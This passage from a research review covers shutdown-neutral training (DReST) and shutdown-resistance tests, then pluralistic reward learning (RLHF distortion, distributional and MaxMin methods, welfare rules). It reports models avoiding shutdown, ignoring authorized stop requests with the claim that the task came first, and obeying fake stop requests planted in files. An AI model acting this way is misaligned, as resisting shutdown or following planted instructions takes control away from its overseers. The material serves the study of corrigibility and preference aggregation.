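A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* used larger models and a wider range of tasks. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, then gave them 500 prompts of an unfamiliar kind. In these, influencing the time of shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at every given length, as hiding the remote did:

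| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where this was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 30% | 1% |
| Llama, before DReST | 42% | 53% |
| Llama, after DReST | 23% | 0% |

The models had learned from choices with certain outcomes, so the test shows some transfer to choices under uncertainty. More random behaviour can't explain the result, since it would have moved the probabilities towards 50%. But a 30% chance of accepting a lower score to delay shutdown is still far from zero. When influencing shutdown didn't lower its score, Qwen was close to indifferent, as the theory predicts. Llama avoided influencing shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so it had learned to avoid this more broadly than intended.

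In all the language-model tests, the models chose from written options. Cullen and colleagues plan to test larger agents that use computers, and to check whether DReST agents are useful in the ordinary sense, not only relative to the length they choose.

Thorstad thinks neutrality could make agents much less useful. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always delays shutdown collects 4, while a neutral one averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the first agent would collect 100 and the neutral one would average 51, and the gap can grow without limit. Thornley answers that agents following Neutrality+ can still be useful, since they act like ordinary agents that are certain they can't affect when they will be shut down. Such a robot would still plan a full day's deliveries, but it might refuse to pay for maintenance whose only benefit was to keep it running longer, even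 if its owners wanted that.

Neutrality doesn't guarantee safe successors either. In a reply to a reader, one of the researchers accepts that an agent with POST preferences would create other agents if doing so helped enough at each trajectory length, but expects most of these to be exact copies, which would also be neutral. The agent wouldn't give anything up to hide those that weren't exact copies, so people would probably notice them.

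### Shutdown tests on larger models

The largest models in the DReST experiments had about eight billion parameters. Researchers have tested far more capable models for resistance to shutdown, but those tests did not compare reward designs.

Thorstad reviews a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved a series of math problems. Partway through, the models were told that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88–95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply, so unclear instructions may have caused much of it.

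In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into records of agents working on programming and other computer tasks. They tested seven recent models on 150 tasks or sessions, with six different requests at ten points in each, for 63,000 trials in total. The models could check whether a request came from their authorized operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on real developers' sessions.

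Some models carried on even after confirming a request was genuine. On the real sessions, about a quarter of the noncompliant responses said the task came first. This resembles the cup robot's reason for hiding its remote, although a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

The researchers also ran the command-line tasks without any way to check requests. In a separate test they hid fake stop requests in files and search results that the models read, where the right response was to continue:

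| Model | Ignored real requests, with a check | Ignored requests, without a check | Obeyed fake requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

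When nothing verified who sent a stop request, the models that stopped most readily for their operators were generally also the easiest for an impostor to stop. A reward for obeying stop requests therefore also has to depend on who sent them, whether it is the only reward or ranks above four others.

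## Do several reward signals preserve conflicting human values better?

An agent that accepts correction still needs to know whose wishes to follow when people disagree. Developers of language models usually collect choices from many raters and fit one reward model to all of them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes this model as the utility function of a "mythical" user who fits the combined data best but may not resemble any real person.

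Keeping a separate score for each group or value would preserve the disagreement for longer. Whether this helps depends on how much the raters' answers reveal about their preferences and how designers eventually combine the scores.

### Sixty raters against forty

Suppose 100 people compare two answers. Sixty slightly prefer answer A, valuing it 1 point more than B, and forty strongly prefer B, valuing it 10 points more than A. Choosing A instead of B then leaves people 3.4 points worse off on average. But if everyone picks the answer they like better, A wins 60 to 40. The Bradley–Terry formula gives A a score about 0.41 higher than B's, and it would give the same scores if the sixty cared strongly and the forty only slightly.

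Real raters are less consistent, and their inconsistency carries some information. If each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their own points, someone with a 1-point preference picks their favourite 73% of the time, while someone with a 10-point preference almost always does:

| Preference of the sixty for A | Preference of the forty for B | Average gain from choosing A | Votes for A, consistent raters | Votes for A, inconsistent raters |
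|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −3.4 | 60% | 44% |
| 3 | 10 | −2.2 | 60% | 57% |
| 10 | 1 | 5.6 | 60% | 71% |

The inconsistency is enough to put B ahead in the first row but not in the second, where someone with a 3-point preference already picks their favourite 95% of the time, so a 10-point preference can't raise that rate by much.

Gölz and colleagues calculated how much this can lower average utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number β measures how closely choices follow them. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, however many people take part. At β = 5, the best policy can therefore deliver about 2.5 times as much average utility as the one a method finds.

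Standard RLHF does worse, with a distortion of at least about β, which can grow exponentially with β once training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat on average, and its distortion is only about β/2. It uses the same pooled comparisons and keeps no separate rewards, so some of RLHF's loss comes from how it pools people's choices, not from pooling itself. These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller.

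### Pooling as a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that with hidden context and unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. Borda count scores each answer by how often it wins a comparison, averaged over all the other answers.

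A Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose the raters also see a third answer, C. The sixty rank the answers A, B, C, and the forty rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although most people prefer A to B and nobody prefers C to B. The forty put A last, so the rule in effect treats their objection to A as strong. That is a reasonable guess, but it depends on which other answers the developers included. The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the sixty claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

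Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms students who need the money.

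Comparisons lead to the same ranking as average utility if the disagreement about every answer follows the same random pattern. Advice about the Pell Grant violates this condition because people's interests differ far more over the grant than over most other advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context.

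### Learning a spread of scores

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and predicts that A beats B with probability

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, and B has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, A wins 62% of the time. A cautious designer could instead compare the lowest 1% of each range, which begins at about −1 for A and 2.7 for B, and choose B. Another version learns a probability for each of several fixed scores.

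Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both on a dataset in which half of the comparisons concerned helpfulness and half concerned harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
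|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several fixed scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking answers cautiously. With answers ranked by their average score instead, the two new models chose the harmful answer more often than the standard one did, in 30.5% and 32.1% of cases. The experiment tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

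The method also detected the hidden context. In the first version, the answers themselves explained 77–89% of the variation in scores when the data covered one aim, but only 53% when it covered both. A designer could use such a drop as a warning that raters disagree for some unrecorded reason, though a wide range doesn't show who disagrees or why. The first version also uses a normal distribution, which is symmetric, so a cautious designer would mark down both an answer that a few people love and one that a few people hate.

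### Asking raters for more than a choice

Developers can also ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer to another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one. The labellers made over 25,000 of these judgements and reported that each took only about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison.

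In one experiment by Whitfill and Slocum, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on ordinary choices. The aim was to learn one developer's priorities across prompts, not to resolve disagreements between people. Their reward is a single number, so recording the strength of a preference doesn't require a vector.

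Using payments to settle disagreements would be questionable, because the students who most need a Pell Grant have the least to spend. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payment figures by the standard deviation of those figures. This corrects for differences in wealth, but it would also remove any real difference in how much people care overall.

Another option is to let raters decline to choose. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026), a rater who compares two trajectories can prefer either one, call them equal or call them incomparable. The model gives each response a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score:

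- first is better: half the sum of the differences on all objectives
- second is better: minus that amount
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ × (how far the differences diverge from one another) + β

Here α, β and γ describe the rater, so this β isn't the one in the distortion results. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0 and γ is 0.5, and one robot trip is 4 points better than another on speed but 3 points worse on safety. The rater calls the trips incomparable 75% of the time and prefers the first 10% of the time. If the first trip were instead half a point better on both objectives, the differences would still sum to 1, but the rater would call the trips incomparable 20% of the time. A Bradley–Terry rater who added up the objectives would choose the first trip 73% of the time in both cases.

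Drago and colleagues proved that, if the comparisons are varied enough, a designer can recover the sum of the objectives from these responses. With two objectives, the designer can also recover each one, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives would produce the same responses, so a designer couldn't recover separate scores for speed, safety and energy. The results are mostly theoretical, concern conflicts within one rater's mind, and require the designer to know the number of objectives in advance.

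### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, keep a separate reward model for each group of raters. They proved that a single reward model serves a group worse when the group is smaller and its preferences are more distinctive. In an experiment, GPT-4 played the part of raters from two groups with different tastes, and the researchers measured how often one reward model predicted each group's choices:

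| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Once the majority was twice as large, the reward model did no better than chance for the minority.

MaxMin-RLHF sorts raters into groups without using group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats. In the experiments, all the raters were in the right groups after four rounds. The language model then trains on whichever group's average reward is currently lowest.

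Chakraborty and colleagues used the language model Tulu2-7B to compare this method with a single reward model on three pairs of groups. The MaxMin reward models learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the fairest comparison is with a single reward model trained on the same balance. For all six groups, MaxMin's answers beat the original model's more often than the single reward model's answers did, by 1 to 8 percentage points. GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the answers, and there were only 50 test prompts, so the smaller differences mean little.

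Later work found weaknesses in MaxMin-RLHF. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that it serves a minority worse as the minority's share of the data shrinks, which is when the minority most needs protection. In *MPO* (2025), a MaxMin model trained on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour won 56% of comparisons with the original model on harmlessness and 51% on humour, but only 45% on helpfulness. Language models again judged the comparisons.

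It is also hard to tell which group is worst off, because a group's comparisons determine only the differences between its own scores. If two groups' average rewards are 2 and 3, adding 2 to all of the first group's scores fits its choices equally well but makes the second group the worst off. Even with perfect scores, the rule doesn't account for how many people are in each group. Suppose everyone starts with the same score. If policy A would lower the scores of 1% of people by 10 points and policy B would lower everyone else's by 9, the rule selects B.

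### Letting users set the weights

When each user gets a separate answer, designers can leave the disagreement unresolved and let users choose their own weights. Researchers are trying to do this with less computation and to cover more trade-offs. Rewards-in-Context fine-tunes one language model on prompts that state the desired score for each objective. *ParetoHqD* (2025) tested it with 11 weightings of two objectives, from all the weight on one to all the weight on the other, and found that it missed many trade-offs. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) presents MAESTRO, which performed about as well as training a separate model for every weighting, with much less computation. Its tests used LLaMA-2-7B and objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.

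Users still have to supply the weights, as Agnihotri and colleagues point out about PARM, and choosing them is difficult. The effect of a weight depends on how widely each reward model's scores vary, which users can't see. People may also change their minds. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) had participants rate every statement twice and trained their reward model without the ratings of people who were too inconsistent.

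Users can give examples instead of numbers. The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) takes a few example comparisons as input before it scores an answer. As the share of examples that favoured responding rose from 0 to 100%, the model became better at recognizing when a chatbot should respond and worse at recognizing when it should refuse. A user would still have to pick examples that represent what they want.

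*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate reward model for each teacher and offers a choice of six policies, each trained with different weights on the teachers. In simulated tasks, one scripted teacher might want a robot to run fast and another to save energy. Neither an agent with one reward model for all the feedback nor an agent trained on the average of the separate rewards made progress. LEMUR came closest to an agent given the teachers' true preferences.

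This comparison favours LEMUR, because each teacher's score came from whichever of its six policies suited that teacher best. Two teachers could get high scores from two different policies, while the other two agents had only one policy each. The experiment shows that having several policies to choose from helps, but not that separate rewards lead to a better compromise. PbMORL is a fairer comparison, because it also had six policies but pooled the teachers' feedback. LEMUR's hypervolume was 62% higher than PbMORL's on a hopping robot but about the same on the other three tasks. Two of the researchers also acted as human teachers, making 200 comparisons each, and the agent learned a gait between the two styles they wanted.

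User-set weights don't help when everyone must share one result. A household can't run its robot fast for one person and slowly for another on the same trip, and a government has to set one speed limit for a road.

### Rewards for values and rewards for people

Vamplew and colleagues argue that multi-objective learning suits a pluralistic society, where people hold different values and no single ranking is right for everyone. They describe two designs. In the first, each person's overall satisfaction is an objective. In the second, the objectives are values such as freedom or environmental impact. Each person has a utility function over those values, and a further rule combines the people's utilities. Designers can then update one person's priorities without changing the objectives. In 2024, they knew of no agent that fully implemented the second design.

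Both designs leave the final rule open. Suppose three people rate three policies. The rules in the table are the sum, a Gini rule that multiplies the lowest rating by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1, the product (known as Nash welfare), and the lowest rating:

| Policy | Ratings | Sum | Gini rule | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9, 9, 1 | **19** | 30 | 81 | 1 |
| Y | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 30 | 125 | **5** |
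| Z | 8, 7, 3 | 18 | **31** | **168** | 3 |

Separate rewards make this choice visible, but somebody still has to make it. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that the people affected could consult or vote on a set of policies, which would take time and have the familiar problems of voting.

Somebody also has to choose the objectives. Vamplew and colleagues say that the list must include everything that any affected person considers relevant, but lists in practice are much shorter. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025), for example, uses a dataset that rates answers on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A user who cares about privacy could not give it more weight, because it is not on the list. A single overall judgement can be better than a vector here, because a rater who notices a breach of privacy can mark the answer down even if privacy was not listed. Designers could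 keep an overall score alongside the specific ones, though this would bring back the problem of pooling.

Better data would help with both choices. Vamplew and colleagues point to PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated answers on several qualities and said how important each quality was to them. The dataset is entirely in English, and its participants were online workers.

### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

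Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which Pitis applied to an agent's objectives, gives a reason to prefer the sum. Harsanyi proved that if everyone's preferences, and society's, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

A designer who accepts these conditions wants a weighted sum of returns, so Skalse and Abate's proof that a scalar reward can reproduce only such sums is less of a concern.

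But the theorem doesn't justify pooling people's choices, because it adds up utilities, whereas RLHF in effect counts votes. In the example of the sixty and the forty, an equally weighted sum of utilities favours B, while a reward model fitted to consistent choices favours A. To follow Harsanyi, designers need to know how strongly each person feels, and learning separate utilities before adding them is one way to find out. The argument therefore supports using a single number at the end of the process more than at the beginning.

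The theorem doesn't supply the weights either. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, so the designer has to decide how to compare one person's utilities with another's. Harsanyi's conditions also require everyone to agree on the probabilities. Pitis shows that a fixed weighted sum can't combine the preferences of people with different discount factors if today's best plan must still be best tomorrow.

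Some economists reject Harsanyi's conditions. Suppose two flatmates want the robot to play different music, and each gets 1 point for their own choice and 0 for the other's. With equal weights, always playing the first flatmate's music is as good as tossing a coin every day. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a coin toss is fairer because it gives both people a chance. Accepting his objection means dropping the requirement that society's preferences satisfy independence, which the worst-off rule also violates when applied to averages. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that if people care about fair treatment, their utilities should already include it.

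### What people thought of the compromises

Few experiments have asked the people who disagree to judge the result. Bakker and colleagues came closest. They asked small groups of British participants to write their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters then drafted statements that each group might accept. A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each of 16 drafts, given that person's own opinion. A welfare rule combined the predictions to pick one draft, which the participants then rated.

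Participants preferred these statements to those of a prompted language model more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinion written by a person more than 65% of the time. The method also clearly beat a version that skipped ranking the drafts, so predicting each person's agreement helped. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the statement.

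The main results used the average of the predictions. Bakker and colleagues also compared several welfare rules, ranging from the average prediction to the lowest, and found no reliable difference in average agreement or in the agreement of the least satisfied member. One possible reason is that all the drafts came from a model trained to write consensus statements, so a draft that pleased the group on average may usually have pleased its least satisfied member too. Williams similarly found little difference among seven ways of combining scores for separate principles.
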